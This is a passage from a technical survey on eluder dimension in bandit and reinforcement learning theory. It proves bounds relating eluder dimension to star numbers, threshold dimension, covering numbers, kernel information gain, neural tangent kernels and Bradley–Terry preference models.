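| x₆ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to the zero function, the class in which one of n actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0 has star number n and threshold dimension 1, while the class of step functions on n points has star number 1 and threshold dimension n. Both quantities come from older learning problems. In active learning, where the learner chooses which examples a person should label, the star number determines how many labels the learner needs. The threshold dimension is finite exactly when online learning is possible, meaning that a learner can predict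 labels with bounded excess error even when an adversary chooses the examples one at a time.

Star sequences and threshold sequences are both eluder sequences, so the eluder dimension is at least the larger of the two numbers. Li and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If k is the larger of the two numbers, all relative to the same reference function, then

k ≤ eluder dimension ≤ 4^k.

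The proof of the upper bound uses a graph with one point for each input in an eluder sequence of length 4^k and an edge between every two points. The edge between xⱼ and a later input xᵢ is red if fⱼ agrees with f* at xᵢ, and blue if it differs. The colours record the question marks in the table. A set of inputs whose edges are all red forms a star sequence, and a set whose edges are all blue forms a threshold sequence.

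By Ramsey's theorem, a large enough graph contains k + 1 points whose edges all have the same colour. To find them, we take the earliest point and choose a colour that at least half of its edges have. We keep only the points at the other ends of those edges, then repeat with the earliest point that remains. Each round leaves at least 2^(m−1) of 2^m points, so 4^k = 2^(2k) points are enough for 2k rounds with at least one point left over. We choose the same colour in at least k of the 2k rounds, and the earliest points from those k rounds, together with a leftover point, form the required set. The class therefore has a star or threshold sequence of length k + 1, which contradicts the choice of k.

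The exponential gap between the bounds is necessary. Li and colleagues take the table for N inputs and replace each question mark with the result of a coin toss. Any choice of k rows and k columns, in a given order, forms a star or threshold sequence with probability at most 3·2^(−k(k−1)/2), and there are about N^(2k) such choices. For k slightly above 4·log₂N, the expected number of these sequences is below 1, so at least one way of filling in the table produces none. With N = 2²⁰, their argument gives a class whose eluder dimension is about a million while its star number and threshold dimension are both at most 162.

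### The single scale fails for real values

With real-valued functions, one can define a threshold sequence at scale ε by requiring fᵢ to differ from f* by more than ε at xᵢ and at every later input, and the squared differences at earlier inputs to add up to at most ε². The upper bound is then false. Li and colleagues' counterexample consists of N functions on N inputs, with

fⱼ(xᵢ) = 0 for i < j, fⱼ(xᵢ) = ε for i = j, and fⱼ(xᵢ) = 0.99ε for i > j.

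With the zero function as the reference and a scale of 0.995ε, each function exceeds the scale only at its own input and is zero at all earlier inputs, so the eluder dimension is N. The threshold dimension is 1, because a threshold sequence of length 2 would need a function that exceeds the scale twice. The star number is 2, because with three inputs the function for the earliest input would equal 0.99ε at the two later ones, and those squares sum to nearly 2ε².

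At scale 0.9ε the same class has threshold dimension N, so the example works only if every quantity is measured at the same scale. Li and colleagues leave the real-valued case to future work, but the colouring argument gives a weaker version if the threshold dimension can be measured at a smaller scale. If the eluder dimension at scale ε is at least k²·4^(k−1), then either the star number at scale ε or the threshold dimension at scale ε/√k is at least k.

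To prove it, we first bound the differences at earlier inputs. Each fᵢ differs from f* by more than ε/k at fewer than k² earlier inputs, since the squared differences there add up to at most ε². We can therefore split the inputs into k² groups so that, within a group, each fᵢ differs from f* by at most ε/k at every earlier input. The largest group has at least 4^(k−1) inputs. Colour each pair of inputs in this group blue if the earlier input's function differs from f* by more than ε/√k at the later input, and red otherwise. By Ramsey's theorem, some k of these inputs have all their pairs the same colour. If the colour is red, each function's squared differences at the other inputs add up to less than k·ε²/k = ε², so the k inputs form a star sequence at scale ε. If it is blue, each function's differences at later inputs all exceed ε/√k and its squared differences at earlier inputs add up to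 less than ε²/k, so the k inputs form a threshold sequence at scale ε/√k.

### Two-valued classes must be finite

Hanneke's condition for two-valued classes is that the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the class contains finitely many functions. For a class F,

log₂|F| ≤ eluder dimension ≤ |F| − 1.

Li and colleagues had already proved the upper bound. The lower bound is Hanneke's and has a short proof by the pigeonhole principle. We pick an input at which two members of F disagree, split F by its members' values there, and keep the larger part. We repeat this until only one function is left, which we call the reference. Each step keeps at least half of the functions, so this takes at least log₂|F| steps. The part discarded at each step contains a function that agrees with the reference at all earlier inputs and differs from it at the new one, so the chosen inputs are an eluder sequence.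 If F is infinite, one of the two parts is always infinite, so the procedure never has to stop.

Both bounds are tight. The parities attain the lower bound, and the functions that each reward exactly one of n actions, together with the zero function, attain the upper bound.

This excludes nearly every two-valued class used in machine learning. Hanneke points out that linear classifiers in the plane have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any point on a circle from the others. Preference functions would also be two-valued, apart from ties, if people always chose the answer with the higher reward. Linear rewards with just two features allow infinitely many rankings, so the preference class would have infinite eluder dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry link with bounded rewards, the same linear rewards give a GLM with finite eluder dimension.

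The condition can fail if the functions in the class take infinitely many different values at one input. Hanneke's example is the class of constant functions, one for each natural number. This class is infinite, but a single observation identifies the function, so the eluder dimension is 1.

The lower bound also limits what one can prove with the eluder dimension. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows that a class of two-action policies with eluder dimension d can reach at most 2^d state–action pairs at any one step of a deterministic MDP. By Hanneke's inequality, 2^d is at least the number of policies, so the bound is no better than counting the policies, as the thesis acknowledges.

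### Chains, random classes and a false conjecture

*Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) shows that the eluder dimension of a finite two-valued class is always one less than its height, a quantity from topology and combinatorics. Any set of functions in the class defines a partial function, which keeps the values on which they all agree and leaves the other inputs blank. Adding a function to the set can create more blanks but never fill one in. The height is the length of the longest chain of partial functions that can be made by adding functions to the set, each with more blanks than the one before.

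We can build such a chain from an eluder sequence by starting with the reference and adding fₘ, then fₘ₋₁, and so on down to f₁. Adding fᵢ makes the input xᵢ blank, because fᵢ differs from the reference there. The input was not blank before, because all the functions added earlier agree with the reference at xᵢ. The chain therefore has m + 1 members, and any chain gives an eluder sequence in the same way. Hanneke similarly describes the eluder dimension as the greatest number of times in a row that an observation can shrink the version space, which is the set of functions that fit the observed data.

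Suppose the values of N functions on N inputs are chosen by coin tosses. By a theorem of Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski, quoted by Blondal and colleagues, the height of this class is at most of order log N with high probability. Because of the link between height and eluder dimension, the eluder dimension is also of order log N, about as small as Hanneke's bound allows. But most such classes have a sign-rank of order N, where the sign-rank is the smallest dimension in which planes can separate the two values of every function. A typical two-valued class on finitely many inputs therefore has a small eluder dimension but cannot be represented by a GLM with few features. This is much stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' counting argument that parities are not an isolated case, though random functions resemble human preferences no more than parities do.

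Blondal and colleagues also disprove Li and colleagues' conjecture that a class can have constant eluder dimension, relative to all reference functions, and arbitrarily large sign-rank. They show that a class with star number s has sign-rank at most 2^(2^(O(s·log s))). Their proof uses a theorem from graph theory to cut the table of values into a number of blocks that depends only on s, each with the pattern of step functions on a line. Each block therefore has sign-rank at most 2, and the sign-rank of the whole table is at most the sum of the blocks' sign-ranks. Since the star number never exceeds the eluder dimension, the gap between the eluder dimension and the number of GLM features can grow large only if the eluder dimension grows too. The parities are still a valid example of such a gap, because their eluder dimension grows with d.

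### Real-valued classes and covering numbers

For functions with values between 0 and 1, Hanneke replaces the number of functions by the uniform covering number N(ε). The eluder dimension is finite at every scale exactly when N(ε) is. Write E(ε) for the eluder dimension at scale ε. For every δ below ½,

2·ln N(3ε) / ln( (4/ε²)·ln N(3ε) ) ≤ E(ε) ≤ ⌈1/(1 − 2δ)²⌉ · N(δε),

where one rounds the left side down to a whole number. With δ = ¼, the upper bound is 4·N(ε/4).

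To prove this upper bound, we cover the class with N(ε/4) balls of radius ε/4 and suppose that five functions from an eluder sequence lie in the same ball. The last of them is within ε/2 of the other four at every input. Each of those four differs from the reference by more than ε at its own input, so the last function differs from the reference by more than ε/2 at each of those four inputs. The squares of these four differences add up to more than 4·(ε/2)² = ε², which contradicts the definition. Each ball therefore contains at most four functions from the sequence.

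In the other direction, suppose that no finite number of balls of radius ε covers the class. Then two of its functions must differ by more than 2ε at some input, since otherwise a single ball centered on the midpoint of the functions' range of values at each input would contain them all. Whatever value the reference has at this input, one of the two functions is more than ε away from it. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals sorts the functions into finitely many groups by their values at this input. At least one group still has no finite cover, and the argument repeats inside that group. Hanneke makes the intervals shorter as the sequence grows, to keep the sum of the squared differences below ε².

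The equivalence does not hold at a single scale. Take infinitely many inputs and, for each one, a function that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The constant function ½ is within ½ of all these functions, so N(0.75) = 1. But they give eluder sequences of every length at scale 0.75, so E(0.75) is infinite. Hanneke proves that, for a given ε, E(ε) is infinite if N(ε) is, and finite if the covering number is finite at some scale below ε/2. The covering number at scales between ε/2 and ε doesn't determine whether E(ε) is finite.

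The covering number is also a poor guide to the size of a finite eluder dimension. For linear functions of ten features with values between −1 and 1, at ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 4 or 5 after rescaling the range, and the upper bound is more than 10²⁶. The actual dimension is of order 46, near the lower end. A single ReLU neuron with ten inputs has an eluder dimension in the millions, although the logarithm of its covering number is only slightly larger than that of the linear class.

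### Neural networks with bounded and unbounded weights

The rest of this argument is deduced from Hanneke's theorem and its proof, which do not mention neural networks. Suppose a ReLU network has L layers, each weight matrix has norm at most s, and each input has length at most B. Changing one layer's matrix by Δ changes that layer's output by at most ‖Δ‖ times the length of its input. Each of the other L−1 layers contributes a factor of at most s, so the network's output changes by at most B·s^(L−1)·‖Δ‖ for every input. The output is therefore Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that for some constant Λ, moving the whole weight vector by a distance r changes the output on any input by at most Λr.

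A finite grid of weight vectors is then enough to cover the class. If there are P weights in a ball of radius W, Hanneke's upper bound with δ = ¼ becomes

E(ε) ≤ 4·(1 + 8ΛW/ε)^P.

The eluder dimension of a network with bounded weights and bounded inputs is therefore finite at every scale, but the bound is exponential in the number of parameters. The bound is about 1.6·10³⁴ for the single neuron with ten inputs, and it usually has millions of digits for a network with a million parameters.

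One can avoid the dependence on P by dividing up the inputs instead of the weights. Suppose that no function in the class changes by more than K per unit of distance between inputs, and cut the input space into cells of diameter at most ε/(4K). If an input in an eluder sequence had four predecessors in its own cell, its function would differ from the reference by more than ε/2 at each of them, and the squares would again add up to more than ε². Each cell thus contains at most four inputs from the sequence. For inputs in a ball of radius B in d dimensions, this gives

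E(ε) ≤ 4·(1 + 16KB/ε)^d.

This bound holds for any number of parameters, even infinitely many. Balls in kernel spaces can also have finite dimension with infinitely many features. For a single neuron, the bound also nearly determines the growth rate. As ε shrinks, the dimension grows at most like (1/ε)^d, and the caps on nested spheres show that it grows at least like (1/ε)^((d+1)/2).

A dimension of order (1/ε)^d gives a regret bound of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), ignoring the covering number and logarithms. Optimistic algorithms therefore have sublinear regret for every network architecture with bounded weights. But for a network with 4,096 input features, the factor T^((d+1)/(d+2)) is less than half a percent below T after a million rounds.

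Without a bound on the weights, the dimension is infinite even for one-dimensional inputs. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and use neurons of the form relu(wx + b). Given any increasing sequence of inputs, choose for each xᵢ a neuron that is zero up to xᵢ₋₁ and then rises steeply enough to exceed ε at xᵢ. Comparing these neurons with the zero function shows that the inputs form an eluder sequence, which can be any length. If w is at most 10 and ε = 0.1, this construction needs inputs slightly more than 0.01 apart, so 100 of them fit. Dividing the interval into cells gives a bound of 1,600 for the same values.

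| Class on the interval from 0 to 1 | Eluder dimension at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| θx, with θ between −1 and 1 | Between 4 and 36 |
| θx, with θ unbounded | Infinite |
| relu(wx + b), with w and b between −10 and 10 | Between 100 and 1,600 |
| relu(wx + b), with w and b unbounded | Infinite |
| 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise, with t between 0 and 1 | Infinite |

The second row follows from the doubling construction for linear functions. With unbounded slopes, the construction can start from an arbitrarily short input, so the number of doublings has no limit. Clipping the outputs to [0, 1] does not make the dimension of the unbounded ReLU class finite, because steep ramps still behave like step functions. Smooth sigmoid units with unbounded weights have infinite dimension for the same reason.

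The last row is a hard-threshold unit, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. Its single parameter t is bounded, but the output is not Lipschitz in t, since an arbitrarily small change in t changes the output by 1 at some inputs. The class is infinite and its functions take only two values, so its eluder dimension is infinite by Hanneke's theorem.

On an actual computer, all these dimensions are finite. A network with P weights stored at 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16P) functions, and its eluder dimension is smaller than that. The hard-threshold unit's eluder dimension is at most 65,535.

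Whether the dimension is finite is also a poor guide to how hard a bandit problem is. For every step function in the class, always playing x = 1 earns the maximum reward, so a learner that does this has zero regret even though the eluder dimension is infinite. A ReLU neuron with bounded weights has a finite dimension but can still require an exponential search. Step functions do become hard if an adversary chooses the inputs as contexts, because their infinite threshold dimension rules out online learning.

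## Kernel and infinite-dimensional reward classes

A class with infinitely many parameters can have a small eluder dimension. Let f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …, where the squares of the weights θᵢ add up to at most 1 and the i-th feature φᵢ has absolute value at most 2^(−i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all the features after the tenth together contribute less than 0.0006 to the value of any function in the class. At ε = 0.01, the class therefore behaves almost like a linear class with ten features. The eluder dimension depends on how quickly the features shrink, which the information gain measures for kernel classes.

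### Norm balls and information gain

A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two inputs are. It equals an inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ of feature vectors, which may have infinitely many coordinates. The functions f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ with θ of finite length make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the norm of f is the length of the shortest θ that gives f. A norm ball contains every function whose norm is at most S. Since

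|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ S · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

for all of them, a limit on the norm also limits how fast the functions can vary.

Information gain comes from a model in which f is random. In a Gaussian process with kernel k, the values of f at any inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by k. Suppose that we observe f at x₁, …, xₙ with noise of variance λ, and let K be the n × n matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The observations then carry ½ log det(I + K/λ) units of information about f. Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*, drop the factor ½ and define the maximum information gain as

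γₙ(λ) = max log det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum is over all choices of n inputs. The reward function doesn't have to be random for this quantity to be useful, because the determinant simply measures how many different directions the feature vectors cover. If k(x, x) = 1 and all n inputs are the same, the information gain is only log(1 + n/λ). If their feature vectors are orthogonal, it is n·log(1 + 1/λ), which grows in proportion to n.

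The critical information gain n(c) is the point where this proportional growth stops, defined for a constant c as the smallest n with γₙ(λ) ≤ c·n.

### The two inequalities

For a norm ball of radius S, set λ = (ε/2S)², and let B be the greatest length of a feature vector. Huang and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension E(ε) satisfies

E(ε) < n(log 3/2)

and, for every c > log 2 and every ε < 2BS,

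E(ε) > (n(c) − 1) · (c − log 2) / (log(1 + B²/λ) − log 2).

They use the original definition, with pairs of functions. The upper bound also holds for the one-reference form, which is never larger.

The proof of the upper bound is the determinant argument for linear functions, which also works with infinitely many features. If x is ε′-independent of x₁, …, xₘ for some ε′ ≥ ε, let g be the difference between the parameters of two functions that show this. It has length at most 2S, so with V = λI + Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ as before, we get

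gᵀVg = λ‖g‖² + Σⱼ ⟨g, φ(xⱼ)⟩² ≤ ε² + ε′² ≤ 2ε′².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨g, φ(x)⟩² is at most gᵀVg · u, where u = φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x). The left side exceeds ε′², so u must exceed ½. Adding x to the sequence multiplies det(I + K/λ) by 1 + u, which is more than 3/2. After n independent inputs, the log-determinant is greater than n·log(3/2), but it can't exceed γₙ(λ). An eluder sequence therefore can't reach a length n at which γₙ(λ) ≤ n·log(3/2).

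For the lower bound, Huang and colleagues show that an input with u > 1 is independent of its predecessors. They take the inputs with the greatest total information gain and reorder them so that each adds no more than the one before. The inputs that add more than log 2 come first and form an eluder sequence. This sequence must be long, because the total gain is large and each input adds at most log(1 + B²/λ).

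Huang and colleagues call the two quantities equivalent up to constant factors, which is slightly too strong. The denominator of the lower bound grows like 2·log(1/ε), so the factor is constant only while ε is fixed. The two inequalities also use different values of c, which can matter. For infinitely many inputs with orthogonal feature vectors of squared length 0.75λ, γₙ(λ) is at least n·log 1.75 for every n, so n(log 3/2) is infinite. But no two functions in the ball differ by more than 0.87ε at any input, so the eluder dimension is 0 at scale ε, although it is infinite at scale 0.8ε. As with Hanneke's criterion based on uniform covering numbers, the equivalence holds only if the two quantities can be compared at slightly different scales.

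### Linear, squared-exponential and Matérn kernels

For a linear kernel with d features and feature vectors of length at most 1, γₙ(λ) is at most d·log(1 + n/(dλ)). Setting this equal to n·log(3/2) gives an n of order d·log(1/ε). With d = 10, S = 1 and ε = 0.01, the resulting bound is 348. The doubling construction gives a sequence of length 70 for the same values.

The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), and the Matérn kernels have infinitely many features. A Matérn kernel has a smoothness parameter ν, and the functions in its RKHS have roughly ν derivatives. For ν = ½ it is the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖). *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) finds the information gain of both types on the unit cube in d dimensions by splitting the kernel into two parts.

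For a Matérn kernel, one part depends only on the values of a function on a grid of about M^d points. The other part covers what the grid misses. A function of norm 1 that is zero at every grid point can be at most of order M^(−ν) elsewhere. Janz and colleagues deduce that the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues of K above λ, is at most of order

M^d + (n/λ)·M^(−2ν).

The two terms balance when M = (n/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives (n/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)), and the information gain has the same order. It falls to n·log(3/2) when n is of order λ^(−d/(2ν)). Since λ = (ε/2S)², the eluder dimension is at most of order

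(S/ε)^(d/ν).

The power is small when the functions' smoothness ν is large relative to the number of inputs d. It is 1 when ν = d and 2d when ν = ½.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the part that M^d features miss shrinks faster than exponentially in M. The information gain is then of order L^(d+1)/(log L)^d, where L is about log(n/λ). The same calculation gives an eluder dimension of at most order

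(log(1/ε))^(d+1) / (log log(1/ε))^d.

This is polylogarithmic in 1/ε, but the power grows with d.

*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) gives the same Matérn rate up to logarithmic factors. It relies on an earlier estimate of the information gain, which assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. According to Janz and colleagues, nobody has verified this assumption for either the Matérn or the squared-exponential kernel. The upper bound from Janz and colleagues doesn't need it. Their bound also holds for arbitrarily small λ, which is necessary here because λ shrinks with ε.

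Their lower bounds on information gain require λ ≥ 1, so they don't settle whether the Matérn rate for the eluder dimension is sharp, but a direct construction does. A smooth bump of height ε and width w has a Matérn norm of order ε·w^(−ν), so the ball contains bumps as narrow as (ε/S)^(1/ν). About (S/ε)^(d/ν) of them fit into the cube without overlapping. Each is zero at the centres of all the others, so the centres form a star sequence, and hence an eluder sequence, relative to the zero function.

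The class of all continuous functions includes arbitrarily narrow bumps, so its eluder dimension is infinite, even if all values must lie between −1 and 1 (for ε below 1). Dey and colleagues point out that for any finite set of distinct inputs, some continuous function is zero at all of them and nonzero at a new one. Functions in a Matérn RKHS can approximate any continuous function on the cube as closely as we like, but their norms may have to be arbitrarily large. The kernel therefore keeps the dimension finite only when the norm is bounded.

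| Class on the unit cube | Eluder dimension at scale ε | Growth of the rate from ε = 0.01 to 0.0001, for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d·log(1/ε) | 2 times |
| Squared-exponential ball | At most (log(1/ε))^(d+1) / (log log(1/ε))^d | About 50 times |
| Matérn ball, ν = 5/2 | (1/ε)^(2d/5) | 10⁸ times |
| Matérn ball, ν = ½ | (1/ε)^(2d) | 10⁴⁰ times |
| All continuous functions | Infinite | – |

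### Regret in kernel classes

Dey and colleagues study people who give too much weight to small probabilities, as in cumulative prospect theory. The learner observes ordinary rewards but has to maximise their distorted value. If the noise distribution is known, a change in an action's mean reward changes its distorted value by at most twice as much. The widths in the optimistic analysis therefore at most double, and the general eluder bound on regret still holds up to a constant factor. For a squared-exponential ball, the regret bound is √T·(log T)^(d+1), up to further logarithms.

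For a Matérn ball, the general theorem gives T^(1/2 + 2d/ν), which is below T only if ν > 4d. Dey and colleagues also analyse two algorithms designed for kernels. One is optimistic and bases its confidence intervals on the Gaussian-process formulas. The other works in phases and eliminates actions that are clearly worse than the best.

| Result for a Matérn ball | Regret, up to logarithms | Exponent for d = 10, ν = 5/2 |
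|---|---|---|
| General eluder theorem at scale T^(−2) | T^(1/2 + 2d/ν) | 8.5 |
| Optimistic kernel algorithm | T^(1/2 + d/(2ν+d)) | 1.17 |
| Elimination in phases | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | 0.83 |

Huang and colleagues find a similar gap between two theorems in reinforcement learning. For two-dimensional inputs and a kernel whose i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−20), the theorem based on information gain has exponent 0.64. The one based on the eluder dimension has exponent 1.45, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1.

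The general theorem evaluates the eluder dimension at scale T^(−2). At the best scale, and leaving aside the covering number, a dimension of (1/ε)^p gives regret of order T^((p+1)/(p+2)). With p = d/ν this is T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), the same rate as elimination in phases, so the gap does not mean that the eluder dimension is the wrong size. The covering number makes the bound worse, but the exponent stays below 1 if we choose the covering scale in the same way. In the example with d = 10, the exponent is 29/30, using the covering rate that Dey and colleagues cite.

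No algorithm can do much better than elimination in phases. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that for every non-constant continuous kernel on a compact domain, the worst-case regret over a norm ball is at least of order

√(T·γ_T / log T),

with Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Their proof uses functions that each peak at a different input, with a height of order √(D/T), where D is an effective dimension like the one above. If the peak is at a random input, the average squared signal at any action is only of order 1/T. T observations are then too few to locate the peak, and the learner loses about √(D/T) in a typical round. The total is √(D·T), and γ_T exceeds D by at most a logarithmic factor.

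For kernel balls, then, a fast-growing information gain reflects a hard problem. Negating a neuron made the caps harmless, but it can't help here because the ball contains −f whenever it contains f. Optimism may still increase regret. Ma and Scarlett report that the standard analysis of the optimistic algorithm GP-UCB gives a regret bound of γ_T·√T, while several other methods achieve √(T·γ_T) up to logarithms. The extra factor of √γ_T need not appear in practice. In simulations by Dey and colleagues with 49 actions, their optimistic algorithm had lower average regret than phased elimination at every horizon from 500 to 64,000 rounds.

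### Very wide networks

Kernels also describe neural networks that are very wide and whose weights move only slightly in training. If w₀ is the vector of initial weights and Δ the change, the output is approximately

f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), Δ⟩,

which is linear in Δ. The features of x are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. As the width grows, with the usual random initialisation, the inner products of these features approach a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

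Kassraie and Krause (2021), in *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret*, use this kernel to prove sublinear regret for arbitrary sequences of contexts. For ReLU networks whose inputs are unit vectors in d dimensions, they bound the information gain by order n^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors, when λ is fixed. The Matérn kernel with ν = ½, also called the Laplace kernel, has the same rate on the (d − 1)-dimensional sphere. The rates match because the two kernels have the same function space on the sphere, which *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) proves. Adding more layers therefore changes the norm by at most constant factors.

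We can recover the rate by counting. A function on the sphere is a sum of waves (spherical harmonics), with about k^(d−2) independent waves at frequency k. The kernel gives each of them a weight, its eigenvalue, and *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that for the Laplace kernel this weight falls like k^(−d). With n observations, a learner can detect waves whose weight is above about λ/n, which means frequencies up to (n/λ)^(1/d). There are about (n/λ)^((d−1)/d) such waves. Setting this number equal to n, with λ = (ε/2S)², gives an eluder dimension of order

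(S/ε)^(2(d−1)).

The eluder dimension still depends exponentially on d at infinite width. For d = 10, S = 1 and ε = 0.01, the rate is 10³⁶, ignoring constants. The dimension of a single ReLU neuron with bounded weights grows at most like (1/ε)^d, which is 10²⁰ for the same values. If the inputs occupy only an m-dimensional surface within the sphere, the exponent in the infinite-width rate falls to 2m.

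The regret bounds are correspondingly weak. Early analyses of neural bandits gave regret of order γ_T·√T, which for d = 10 is T^1.4 and grows faster than T. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) credits Kassraie and Krause with solving this problem with a modified algorithm that has regret of order √(T·γ_T), or T^(1 − 1/(2d)). Over a million rounds, this is about 500,000 for d = 10 and within 0.2% of T for 4,096 input features.

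The ordinary linear bound also applies to a linearised network of finite width: with P weights, its eluder dimension is at most of order P·log(1/ε), or about 4.6 million for a million weights at ε = 0.01. That is far below 10³⁶, but the corresponding regret bound of order P√T falls below T only after 10¹² rounds.

### Fixed and learned features

A norm ball of the NTK differs from the class of functions that a wide network can represent. The NTK's features are fixed before any data arrive, and learning only changes their weights. Ordinary training also changes the features. For example, it can rotate the direction θ of a neuron relu(⟨θ, x⟩), which moves the neuron's kink on the sphere.

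In dimension d ≥ 3, the NTK space does not contain even a single ReLU neuron. Because of the neuron's kink, the squared size of its component at frequency k falls only like k^(−4). The squared RKHS norm is the sum of these squared sizes, each divided by the kernel's weight k^(−d). The terms therefore scale like k^(d−4), and their sum over all frequencies is infinite.

The kernel space can still approximate the neuron, but the required norm grows as the error shrinks when d > 3. Keeping only frequencies up to M leaves a mean squared error of order M^(−3) and gives a squared norm of order M^(d−3). A root-mean-square error of δ therefore requires a norm of order (1/δ)^((d−3)/3). No other approximation in the space achieves a smaller order, because low frequencies add the least to the norm. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the norm is about 46,000, although the neuron's weight vector has length 1. With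 S = 46,000 and ε = 0.01, the rate (S/ε)^(2(d−1)) is about 10¹²⁰.

Kernel theorems therefore give no useful guarantee for a reward as simple as one neuron, even though a network can represent it with d weights. Regret theorems for neural dueling bandits, in which a network learns from comparisons, have the same limitation when they measure difficulty by the NTK's information gain or effective dimension.

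## What the Bradley–Terry link does to the eluder dimension

A learner that sees only comparisons never observes a reward, so theorems about learning from preferences use the eluder dimension of the preference class or the difference class instead of the reward class. The difference class contains the reward differences r(a) − r(b) before the sigmoid is applied. Chen and colleagues assume that the preference class has a small eluder dimension. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes this of the difference class and accounts for the sigmoid separately.

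The learner in *OPRIDE* starts with a large set of recorded trajectories without rewards and may ask a person K questions about them. The part of its error that comes from the limited number of questions is at most of order

√( κ · d_diff(1/K) · log(K·M) / (K·(1 − γ)) ).

Here d_diff is the eluder dimension of the difference class, and M is the number of functions in that class. The factor κ describes how nonlinear the link is, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards.

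### From rewards to differences

For linear rewards, taking differences changes the eluder dimension little. The difference r(a) − r(b) equals ⟨θ, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩, which is linear in the same number of features, d. The feature vectors at most double in norm, so the dimension is still of order d·log(1/ε).

For other classes, taking differences can lower the dimension. The class of constant functions has dimension 1, but r(x) − r(y) is always 0, so its difference class has dimension 0. The dimension cannot drop if all the reward functions agree at some input b₀, because r(x) − r(b₀) then differs from r(x) by the same constant for every r. Every eluder sequence x₁, …, xₘ for the rewards therefore gives an eluder sequence (x₁, b₀), …, (xₘ, b₀) for the differences.

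Taking reward differences can also raise the dimension. With four answers and arbitrary rewards, the reward class has dimension 4, because no answer can appear twice in a sequence. But in the difference class, the comparisons 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4 form a sequence of length 5. The comparison 1–3 is independent of the first three because two differences of 0.7ε have squares that sum to less than ε² but add up to 1.4ε. For 2–4, we can take consecutive differences of −0.275ε, 0.55ε and 0.7ε. The squared differences on the four earlier comparisons then sum to about 0.94ε², while the difference on 2–4 is 1.25ε.

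Covering numbers limit how much the link can raise the eluder dimension. If two reward functions are within ε of each other at every input, the reward differences they assign to any pair of inputs are within 2ε of each other. Their preference probabilities are then within ε/2, since the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. By Hanneke's upper bound, the eluder dimension of the preference class at scale ε is at most four times the covering number of the reward class at scale ε/2. So networks with bounded weights and inputs still have a finite eluder dimension after we apply the link.

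### What the sigmoid costs

With linear rewards, the preference class is a GLM, and the general upper bound on its dimension contains the factor (L/μ)², where L and μ are the largest and smallest slopes of the link. The slope of the sigmoid at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). If the rewards span a range of width B, their differences lie between −B and B, and

L/μ = (2 + e^B + e^(−B))/4 = cosh²(B/2).

| Reward range B | Best answer beats worst | L/μ, the factor in the regret bound | (L/μ)², the factor in the dimension |
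|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 | 30 million |

Chen and colleagues' bound on the eluder dimension for generalized linear preferences contains the same squared ratio. For d features and known transitions, their regret bound is of order (L/μ)·d·√K, ignoring logarithms. With ten features, the regret bound falls below K after about 160 comparisons if the reward range is 1, 140,000 if the range is 5, and 3 billion if it is 10.

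The sigmoid adds another exponential factor if we measure regret in reward instead of win probability. Where the sigmoid is flat, a small loss in win probability can correspond to a large loss in reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that measures regret in preferences to avoid a factor of exp(R_max), where R_max is the largest reward. *Avoiding $\mathbf{exp(R_{max})}$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) also aims to remove that factor. But the choice of regret does not affect the eluder dimension. The bound of Chen and colleagues is already stated in win probability, and it still contains L/μ.

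### Whether the exponential factor is real

Li and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it was open whether the factor (L/μ)² is necessary. In *Eluder dimension*, a paper from 2026, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues prove that some exponential growth in the reward range is unavoidable for a closely related class. Instead of probabilities, they use the expected excess log loss. If the true win probability is p and a candidate function predicts q, this is

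p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and grows roughly like the squared difference when q is close to p. They use the ℓ₁ form of the dimension, in which the losses at earlier inputs must add up to at most ε.

In this construction, every input on a list has a true score of −S/2, so its win probability is close to 0. For each input, a different alternative parameter raises that input's score to 0 and its win probability to ½. This parameter leaves the scores of the other inputs near −S/2, where the sigmoid is so flat that their win probabilities barely change. Observations at those inputs therefore do not rule out the alternative, much as observations outside a cap do not reveal a ReLU neuron.

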